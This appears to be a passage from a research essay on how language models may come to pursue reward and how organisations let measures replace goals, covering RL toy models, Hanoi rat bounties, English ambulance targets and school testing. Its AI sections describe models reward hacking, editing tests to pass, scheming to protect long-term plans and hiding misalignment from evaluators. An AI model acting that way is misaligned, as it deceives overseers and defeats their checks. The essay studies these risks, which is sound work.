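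Its written reasoning may not settle the matter either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that speculated about what its testers wanted it to believe about their wishes. It did so at such length that a reader could find support for nearly any interpretation. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests inserting a thought directly into the model's reasoning, such as a recollection of what the grader prefers, and letting it continue. This takes fewer resources than training on thousands of documents, but would not work well for reasoning that the model never writes down.

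### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A language model can earn a high reward by learning each task's methods, without thinking about a grader. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when thinking about the grader would become dominant instead. In the toy model, each attempt at a task is made with or without such thinking. Training makes the more rewarding kind of attempt more common, and the language model also gets better at whichever kind it practises.

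On a single task, thinking about the grader can displace the task's own methods in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start and become dominant before those methods catch up, or it may start out no better but improve faster.

When there are many tasks, how well a lesson carries over from one to another also matters. A trick for reading dates helps with only a few programming tasks, but a habit of asking what the grader will check could help with nearly all of them.

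A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. It borrows a rule from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, in which training pushes a behaviour up in proportion to how often the model already tries it. Suppose that one model thinks about the grader in 1 attempt in 100, and another in 1 attempt in 10,000. On a single task, the second model gets only a hundredth of the push. Now give it N tasks, with as much training on each as before, and suppose that what it learns about graders on one task carries over to every other task at a tenth of the strength. The push grows by a factor of

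1 + 0.1 × (N − 1)

With 991 tasks, this factor is 100, which offsets the thought's rarity. If the thought were 100 times rarer, offsetting its rarity would take 99,991 tasks. Each hundredfold drop in the starting rate requires about a hundred times as many tasks. The full model in *Physics of RL* has a similar pattern, which is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

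Training on a wider variety of tasks can favor reward-seeking even if the total amount of training stays the same. If 100 tasks share the training that one task had before, the methods specific to each task improve at 1% of the earlier speed. But the habit of thinking about the grader carries over between tasks. If training on each of the other 99 tasks strengthens that habit a tenth as much as training on the task itself, the habit grows at (1 + 0.1 × 99) ÷ 100, or about 11%, of the earlier speed.

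This argument assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as other skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help a language model that is thinking about the grader, which is unlikely. One reader objected that the toy model leaves out the difficulty of learning. If thinking about the grader works only by drawing on a task's own skills, training might gain more by improving those skills directly.

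In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures behind it. They tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

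A similar idea has already worked for more ordinary behaviour. The developers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted how a behaviour would spread from how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. For the reward itself, their equation is

rate of increase in reward = constant × spread of rewards among the model's attempts

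The spread is the standard deviation among attempts at the same task. If every attempt earns the same reward, training cannot reinforce some attempts over others, and the reward stops rising. The developers fitted the constant on one run, and their predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains that followed. They used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits, including needless formatting. These results support the general picture of training as selection, but they do not show that reward-seeking has the advantage *Physics of RL* assumes.

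### Other goals that earn the same reward

Even if training favours a single general goal, that goal need not be reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar goals would do equally well in training and are about as simple. The paper defines a fitness-seeker as a model that pursues its own selection, or something that leads almost directly to being selected.

One kind of fitness-seeker wants a high score for the whole attempt, or episode, and this is the usual picture of a reward-seeker. Another cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards from that point on:

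return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

Here γ is the discount. A third pursues influence in deployment, which means being the model that the company uses.

Language models usually get one reward, at the end of an attempt. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals the reward for the whole attempt, so a model that cares about the return behaves exactly like one that cares about the reward. A model that wants influence also has to score well, or its developers will change or replace it. The training data are therefore consistent with all three goals, just as the smile machine's training data were consistent with more than one goal.

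A scheming model, one that scores well only to protect a long-term plan, would also fit the data. But it would have to keep reasoning about how a high score serves its plan, and Redwood Research expects that reasoning to fade if it never affects the reward.

The differences could matter a great deal outside training. Redwood describes an "honest test", in which developers give a model real control over its own training process inside an isolated computer system, and tell it truthfully that they may not deploy it if it misbehaves. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, while one that wants influence should leave the controls alone so that the developers keep it. Developers who reject every model that fails the test could therefore end up with one that wants influence and is harder to detect, or with a reward-seeker that has learned not to trust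 them.

A reward-seeker might monitor copies of itself reasonably well. If developers reward it for reporting misconduct, it has little reason to cover up for another copy, because it gains nothing from that copy's success. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives this lack of a shared goal as one reason to think such models are easier to defend against than schemers, although vastly more capable ones would still be extremely dangerous. These predictions are about models with a single motive. Real models probably have mixed motives, and even a small desire for long-term power could change what they do when they expect no consequences.

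### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, found that learning to cheat on training tasks could lead a model to serious misconduct of other kinds. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The team started with a model trained to predict text and used invented documents or its prompt to tell it about ways to cheat. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme.

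Because the team supplied the ideas for cheating, the study shows what can happen after a model discovers a cheat rather than how often models discover one. It also shows that a faulty indicator can cause harm beyond bad work on the task it measures. Similarly, a school would have more to worry about than its pupils' knowledge of the subject if copying answers also made them more likely to steal.

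Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models learn to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. That would also explain why Redwood's cheating models sided with the grader even on something as trivial as how to write a list. Alternatively, a model may draw a broader conclusion about what kind of assistant it is, though both explanations could be true.

### Permission to cheat

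Developers cannot close every loophole in a grader, so some try to change what a model learns when it exploits a loophole. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it is allowed to use the loophole.

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 whenever the code passes its tests, and honest attempts pass 60% of the time. A model that does what its developers want receives an average reward of 0.6, while a model that edits the tests receives 1, so training favours the model that disregards the developers. If the instructions say that editing the tests is fine on this occasion, an obedient model can edit them too and also receive 1. Training then still rewards cheating, but it no longer favours disobedience.

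The remedy works because reward constrains a model's actions more than its motives for them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests that developers might use this gap to preserve good motives even in training that rewards bad actions.

Experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, suggest that inoculation helps. Højmark and colleagues summarise the results as showing a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behaviour. They cite a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until something in the context triggers it. Developers who test an inoculated model only in familiar settings may therefore think the problem has gone.

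Inoculation also does not fix the grader, and the model may still learn the shortcut. But Redwood Research points out that after training with inoculation, developers can remove the permission to cheat and count how often the model still cheats. If it cheats often, it has learned more than to follow that instruction.

### Rewarding good traits

Developers can also directly reward the behaviour they want. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, admitting uncertainty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The conversations covered health, law, engineering and other fields, and put the model under some pressure to behave badly. The team mixed a small number of them into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the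 resulting model with one trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing.

The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health. When the team instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still gave better answers about health.

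The model was also harder to corrupt. Prompts that told it to play a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model, while requests to be more helpful worked equally well on both. It also held up better when the team trained it to give bad medical advice, especially on tests outside medicine. This last result is weaker evidence because the model it was compared with had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

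OpenAI did not release its conversations, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, wrote their own and repeated the experiment on smaller, open models. With GPT-OSS-20B, as in the original experiment, the gains spread to new fields and the model resisted harmful characters. The effects were much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their conversations were not good enough to teach those models much, and that the models had less room to improve.

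Højmark and colleagues object that any such training may change a model's beliefs about reward without changing its values. If a model pursues what its grader rewards, then rewarding honesty may teach it only that graders reward honesty. The benchmarks that Jagadeesh and colleagues used cannot rule this out, because they are graded too. A reward-seeker that had learned that graders reward honesty, caution and fairness would improve on many benchmarks at once, in fields it had never trained on. It might also refuse to play a harmful character if it expected the grader to penalize that.

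Some early evidence supports the objection. In a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, the benefits of training a model against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training.

To check this with the two-copy method, researchers could take a model before and after training on good traits, and use documents to convince copies of each that the grader now prefers a finished task to a kept promise. If the trained model then stopped keeping its promises, the training would have changed little except what the model believes about the grader. If it still kept them, it would have come to value honesty apart from the score.

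## How measures replace goals in organisations

A language model acquires all its values in training, whereas a teacher or an ambulance driver starts work already caring about some things and usually understands what the employer's measure is for. People can still pursue a measure at the expense of the goal, for reasons that are easy to confuse.

Some people do not care about a measure but game it for pay or to avoid trouble. Others apply a rule for so long that keeping it becomes the point of the job, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the displacement of goals. When a manager mistakes a measure for the thing it measures, accounting researchers call it surrogation. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term value capture for cases where people adopt a simplified metric as one of their own values.

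| | What has changed in the person | If the measure no longer brings any reward | If someone shows that the measure has diverged from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gaming** | Nothing | The person stops. | The person carries on, having known already. |
| **Goal displacement** | Keeping the rule has become an end. | The person carries on. | The person carries on. |
| **Surrogation** | The person takes the measure for the goal. | The person may carry on, believing that it serves the goal. | The person changes course, if convinced. |
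| **Value capture** | The metric has become one of the person's own values. | The person carries on. | The person carries on, perhaps with regret. |

Outside the laboratory, researchers have rarely been able to run either test. One person can also fit several rows at once.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902 the French rulers of Hanoi feared an outbreak of plague, which researchers had recently traced to the fleas on rats. Brown rats had arrived by ship and train and were thriving in the new sewers under the French part of the city, and some climbed out of the toilets. Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so the city offered a bounty to anyone who killed one.

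The historian Michael Vann found the story in a French archive, in a file of about a hundred daily forms. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that the forms recorded a few hundred dead rats a day in April, then often between 7,000 and 14,000, and once more than 20,000. The numbers later fell, and the last form, in July, recorded none. In Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), Vann explains that officials asked for tails because they did not want thousands of carcasses at the city hall, and that they paid about a penny for each. After about three months they noticed live rats without tails outside the city. Villagers were breeding rats for the bounty, and smugglers were bringing more from all over northern Vietnam.

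The breeders supplied tails from rats that were still alive. The smugglers may have killed theirs, but killing rats in the countryside did little to protect Hanoi. Vann sees the breeders as colonial subjects who outwitted a state they had no reason to help, which makes this an unusually clear case of gaming. Nobody knows how many of the tails came from the sewers, because the forms don't contain that information.

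Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, collected more ordinary cases in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). An insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately, so it counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid, but seldom when they were overpaid. The company also tracked how many claims its staff paid within two days, so writing to a doctor to clear up a doubt counted against them. New employees soon learned the office motto, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr argues that such employees are responding sensibly to what their employer rewards, and that the fault lies in the reward. However, he chose his cases as illustrations because they fit this argument.

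### An ambulance in eight minutes

English health care in the early 2000s offers much better data, because the government counted almost everything and the rest of the United Kingdom served as a comparison. From 2001 the health department gave hospital trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Ambulance trusts joined the scheme in 2002. The ratings depended largely on a few key targets. Newspapers printed them, and six of the first twelve chief executives whose hospital trusts received no stars lost their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning.

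The main ambulance target was to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening, known as category A, within eight minutes. All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted it, with different deadlines, but only England built it into a public ranking. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the results. England met the target on average from 2003. Wales and Scotland stayed below 60% in the middle of the decade, and Northern Ireland managed 51% in 2005–06. When the Welsh service fell short, its government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%. The Welsh service spent more per person than rural English ones and still did worse, so money does not explain the gap between the two countries.

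Within England, the services improved most where it counted towards their stars.

| Standard | Part in the star rating | English services meeting it in 2000–01 (of 32) | In 2004–05 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75% of category A calls within 8 minutes** | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| **95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural)** | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| **95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes** | Minor target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 7 |
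| **75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes** | None | 1 | 1 |

The third row comes close to the test of removing the reward. Performance worsened in the six months after the minor target was dropped, as it would if the services had pursued the target only for the rating. But the number of services meeting it had already fallen from 18 to 11 in the two years before it was dropped, so dropping it may not have caused the decline.

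Some of the improvement was false, because staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" the response times. Inspectors plotted how many calls each service had recorded at each response time. Where crews and control rooms report honestly, the number of calls declines unevenly as the times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. In some services the inspectors found a spike just before eight minutes and a shortage just after it. They used the number of calls between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, and compared this with the recorded number.

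Bevan and Hamblin still conclude that the gains were substantial, because the most drastic corrections could have raised a service's figure by at most 6%, while the services had improved by up to 20% since 1999. They are more troubled that services applied the definition of category A differently. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in this category and others more than 50%. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms upgraded calls they could reach in time and downgraded the rest, but inspectors found firm evidence of this only once.

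### Other figures, other tricks

Hospitals had a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share of patients who waited longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Some hospitals met the target partly by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while officials were measuring. Others kept patients outside in ambulances until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours of entering. A separate target required hospitals to move emergency admissions from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some redefined the trolleys in their hallways as beds.

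Patient surveys provide a check independent of the hospitals' own records. In 2004–05, 96% of waits were within four hours according to official figures, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported waits that short, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they had no star rating to improve. Their answers suggest that waits did get shorter, though by less than the official figures implied.

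Official figures show that by March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned operation, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. But auditors making spot checks at 41 English trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Across the studies Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true range could be wider.

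One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. This was the worst recorded harm, and it involved no false figures. The same pattern appears in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which raising what the indicator counts takes resources from what it omits.

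It is less clear than it should be whether faster ambulances saved lives. The case for the target rested on Scottish data about cardiac arrest patients whom ambulances had reached within 14 minutes. Only 6% of these patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. But eight minutes is not a medical threshold, and sooner is always better. Ambulance staff often complained that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes and saving them counted as a failure. Bevan and Hamblin wanted the services to also report how often patients' circulation returned after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but this figure did not, the discrepancy would need explaining.

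The target stayed in place after the star ratings ended. By the middle of the next decade, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, ambulance services were sending several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived in time. One in four vehicles sent turned back before reaching the patient, while people with less urgent needs, whose calls had no target, sometimes waited for hours.

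### When the rule becomes the job

Merton was interested in officials who do not cheat, unlike control-room staff who knowingly alter response times. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he argued that a large office needs staff who follow its rules reliably, and so trains and promotes people for their devotion to the rules. In time, staff come to treat the rules as absolute, whatever their original purpose. Merton wrote that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value", which is almost how Yudkowsky put it in 2007.

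His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Balchen spent part of that time in Antarctica with Richard Byrd's American expedition and flew Byrd over the South Pole. Officials ruled that the voyage had interrupted his residence. The residence rule was presumably meant to show that an applicant had ties to the country, and Balchen's service on an American expedition was strong evidence of such ties.

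The case does not prove that the officials had come to value the rule for its own sake. Merton pointed out that their careers depended on seniority and a steady record, which gave them good reason to be cautious. Applying a rule strictly protects an official from the blame that would follow from bending it and being wrong. To show goal displacement, someone would have to remove the fear of blame and see whether the officials still applied the rule strictly. Merton reported no such test and ended his essay with a list of questions for research.

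A target rewards anyone who finds a new way to reach it, so people tend to game it inventively. When a rule becomes an end in itself, an office instead keeps doing the same thing, even in a case nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

### Mistaking the score for the strategy

Suppose a company competes by keeping its customers satisfied, and measures satisfaction with a survey. A manager must choose between two projects. The first would raise the survey score by 8 points and real satisfaction by 2, because it mostly consists of reminding happy customers to fill in the form. The second would raise the score by 3 and satisfaction by 6. The second project serves the strategy better, but a manager who has stopped distinguishing the score from the strategy picks the first, and may sincerely believe that it is better for customers.

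Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with two experiments that varied how managers earned their pay. Surrogation was stronger when pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. They explain it by attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a manager may answer "Will this raise the score?" instead of the harder question, "Will this please our customers?"

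Several measures could help for another reason too. Suppose the company in the example also counts repeat purchases and settled complaints, and the first project raises these by 1 and 0 while the second raises them by 6 and 5. The totals are now

first project: 8 + 1 + 0 = 9

second project: 3 + 6 + 5 = 14

Together, the measures are a better indicator of the strategy, so even a manager who believes in them blindly now makes the right choice. A company would welcome either this effect or a drop in confusion between the measures and the strategy, but only the drop in confusion would mean that the manager had kept the strategy in mind.

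In a second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement* (2013), the same three researchers studied how managers' part in making a strategy affects surrogation. Managers who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less, but to the researchers' surprise, those who only deliberated about it showed no such reduction. Thinking about the strategy's purpose therefore seems not to explain the whole effect, since deliberating should prompt that too. Perhaps people keep a purpose in mind better when they have committed themselves to it. The result lends some support to Yudkowsky's remark that people seldom lose track of plans they devised themselves.

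When people are paid according to a measure, it is hard to tell whether they have mistaken it for the goal, because they have a good reason to pursue a higher score either way. This difficulty affects an experiment reported in Akinyele (2019), *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*. Eighty online workers played managers, each reading a short case and making decisions for $2.50 plus further pay, up to $9 in total. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. Whether the imaginary company valued control or flexibility made no significant difference, but with only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

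A later paper, *Surrogation*, removes this ambiguity by showing that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when they earned nothing by it. The paper also supports the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal distinct. This fits a brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases describing measures than to phrases describing strategies. Measures therefore seem more concrete than strategies, though this alone does not show that people confuse the two.

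Such clean comparisons are rarely possible in real companies. Employees of Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Surrogation is one possible explanation, since the bank used sales figures to track how well it was building relationships with its customers. But an article in the NZ Herald lists other possible causes, including hard quotas, relentless pressure to meet them, and managers who were willing to accept ten poor accounts to get one good one. A clerk who opens a false account to keep a job is gaming the measure rather than confusing it with the goal. The laboratory evidence that surrogation exists is fairly good, but nobody has shown how much of the damage it causes in a scandal like this.

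### Metrics that people take home

People may pursue a measure even when nobody pays them to, as when the owner of a fitness tracker tries to walk 10,000 steps. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes people who begin with values that are rich and hard to put into words, such as health or understanding, and then enter a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version, such as a step count or a citation rate. The simple version comes to dominate their reasoning. Clear numbers have an advantage in arguments, including arguments with oneself, because they are easy to compare and to justify to others.

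This fully treats a means as an end, since the metric still guides choices that no employer will see. Nguyen objects that the metric may be inaccurate, and also that it leaves out whatever depends on the individual, because institutions design metrics to work across many people and places. Nguyen compares adopting a metric as one's own value to buying clothes off the rack instead of having them tailored.

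Nguyen supports a philosophical argument with familiar examples but does not measure how often value capture happens or how long it lasts. A walker who tries to raise a step count may still want health and find the count motivating. To find out, one would have to take the tracker away or offer exercise that improves health more but registers no steps.

### What a chain of delegation loses

*Lost Purposes* gives a more general reason why this happens in organisations. A single buyer in the car-door example can see how opening the door leads to getting the chocolate, but in a large organisation different people are responsible for different steps. Each can be rewarded today only for something that others can measure today.

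Yudkowsky's main illustration is the American school textbook. The committee members who buy the books will never have to learn from them. They compare books by the number of subjects covered, so publishers include as many as they can. The committees for different years do not coordinate. A teacher gets through less than a quarter of the book, and the next year's teacher starts again from the beginning. Bureaucrats need progress that shows within the year, and politicians need to look busy before an election. The pupils would benefit from better books, but they cannot vote or sit on the committee.

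An invented calculation shows how quickly such losses could add up. Suppose there are four links between what pupils learn and what a minister sees, that each report has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and that the errors are independent. The minister's figure then has a correlation with learning of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

If each of the four links also passes on only half of the credit or blame for the final result, the person at the far end receives a sixteenth of it. The loss at each link looks tolerable by itself. But this calculation holds only if nobody can see past their neighbour in the chain. A minister who tests a sample of pupils directly, or an official who surveys patients, skips most of the links.

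Yudkowsky cites a study in the San Francisco Bay Area in which 80% of elementary teachers reported spending less than an hour a week on science, and blames preparation for mandatory tests. In 1996, Chicago began to hold schools and pupils accountable for test scores. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Brian Jacob found that mathematics and reading scores then rose sharply on the test used for this purpose, but that younger pupils made no such gains on a state test that wasn't. Teachers also spent less effort on science and social studies, kept more pupils back a year and placed more of them in special education.

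Some teachers cheated. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's answer sheets for classes with suspicious runs of identical answers and scores that jumped one year and sank the next. Their paper *Rotten Apples* (2003) estimates that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms a year. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found a subtler response in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). After the reforms, pupils in the middle of the range improved, but the weakest did not. When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, helping a child who has no chance of passing does not improve the rating.

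This evidence supports the claim that organisations get what they measure, but not the essay's gloomier suggestion that many school systems were collapsing into something "not much better than nothing". *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by Thomas Dee and Jacob, used results from a test that did not affect any school's rating. It compared states where the national No Child Left Behind law introduced school accountability with states that already had it. By 2007 the law had raised the mathematics scores of nine- and ten-year-olds by 0.23 standard deviations, a respectable gain, but had no detectable effect on their reading.

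The effects of school ratings can also depend on which threshold a school is close to. David Deming and colleagues followed Texan pupils into adulthood for *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). Pupils at high schools that risked the lowest rating scored higher, were more likely to finish a degree, and earned more at 25. At schools trying to win a better rating, pupils overall gained nothing, and those with low scores ended up with less education and lower earnings.

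None of these studies varied the number of links between the pupil and the person in charge, so Yudkowsky's claim that each extra link does further damage remains untested. A 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, with only one employer and one worker, suggests that serious distortion can occur without a long chain. As Bevan and Hood summarise it, if important parts of the work go unmeasured, the results will be seriously distorted whether the employer uses a few good measures or a larger set of poor ones.

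### Whether the purpose was there to lose

An organisation that seems to have lost its purpose may be successfully pursuing another one. Kerr listed hypocrisy among the causes of bad rewards, since some employers get the behaviour they want while claiming to want something nobler. In Soviet industry, ministries reported the same output figures as the factories they supervised, so they had no wish to expose false ones. Bevan and Hood raise a similar suspicion about the English government, which received early warnings about altered figures and did little in response. The system worked well if the government's aim was to announce shorter waits before an election.

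This objection is worth raising in any particular case, but it can be made to fit whatever an organisation does, because someone can say afterwards that the organisation meant to do it. A fair test would be to find a cheap reform that would serve the stated goal without hindering the suspected goal, and see whether the organisation adopts it.

Another objection is that critics collect failures but overlook how the alternative performs. Wales and Scotland avoided public rankings partly because they trusted professionals to improve once they knew their results, and their ambulances continued to arrive late. Bevan and Hamblin describe a controlled experiment on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin that supports the English approach. Researchers published a report on the quality of care at some of the hospitals, sent a private report to the managers of others, and gave the rest nothing. The hospitals in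 the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. They did so to repair their reputations rather than to win patients, since their market share did not change.

In 1989, New York State began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. By 1992 it had the lowest adjusted rate in the country. Researchers found that the reports also gave surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients. Bevan and Hamblin conclude from such cases that a measure nobody has any reason to game will probably not change what anyone does.

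People who already want to achieve the goal can also use a measure as a rule of thumb. A paramedic who wants patients to live can aim to arrive within eight minutes, and will still hurry once that time has passed. If keeping measure and goal apart takes effort, as the experiments on surrogation suggest, it may be sensible to treat the measure as the goal in ordinary cases. The danger comes in unusual cases, and from colleagues who do not share the goal. Bevan and Hood fear that honest organisations will learn to game their measures when they see others prosper by doing so.

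### How employees differ from trained machines

An English ambulance service in 2003 and a boat circling a lagoon for points both did more of whatever raised the score, and neither improved at what the score left out. No one had to intend this result. The machine is most like the organisation as a whole, because organisations adjust partly by selection. Dismissing the chief executives of hospitals without stars, for example, is a crude version of what training does to a policy.

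The comparison with reinforcement learning is much weaker for individuals. Reinforcement learning changes the network that chooses the next action, whereas a salary usually doesn't change a person's values, at least for a while. Someone breeding rats in Hanoi could therefore stop the day the bounty ended. A trained agent that pursues an indicator, like the agents that hoarded useless keys, continues until something corrects it. Value capture suggests that people's values can also change, but more slowly, and Julian Le Grand, a British expert on social policy, has argued that targets can turn public-spirited "knights" into self-interested "knaves".

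Employees can also pursue the goal when it conflicts with the measure. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the operations before the government intervened. An agent in CoinRun could not have told its designers that they had put the coin in a misleading place. Language models fall somewhere between employees and the CoinRun agent, because they can describe what their developers probably intended. But the experiments on reward-seeking suggest that a model can know what its developers intended without acting on it.

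### What organisations can do

Since gaming depends on motive and opportunity, the simplest remedy is to check the figures. The English authorities checked them only occasionally, so the counter-pressure that John and colleagues consider necessary was almost absent. Inspectors had identified the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet its control room altered the times of nearly 600 more category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectors' report.

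Bevan and Hood would also make the checks less predictable. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but not which ones are switched on. Similarly, a health service could announce its priorities but not reveal exactly when and how it measures them until afterwards. Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on deaths, applied to the old records, would have picked him out by 1988. They think that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would have kept the number of deaths just under it. These proposals are plausible, but Bevan and Hood report no trial of them, and random checks are less fair if careers depend on the outcome.

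Using more measures helps reduce surrogation. After the scandal, Wells Fargo moved from emphasising one measure to using several customer-focused ones, according to NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*. But this remedy has limits, since English hospital ratings drew on about 50 targets and indicators and still missed the eye patients. Managers could lose their jobs over only a few of these, and those few mattered more than the total number.

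Letting staff choose the strategy worked in the laboratory, but it would not have helped in Hanoi, where the rat catchers wanted something else from the start. Sharing the consequences might help. Yudkowsky half-seriously suggests improving bad schools by making politicians attend them, which would give the people at the far end of the chain the information and incentive they lack.

Staff already have some of that information. The audit that exposed false response times at six English ambulance services in 2006 began when employees at one of them contacted the health service's fraud investigators. Bevan and Hood cite a finding that inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely complete a visit without a useful tip-off from staff. Bevan and Hood therefore wanted inspectors to keep visiting in person, at a time when the English system was moving towards self-assessment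 and data that officials could read at their desks.
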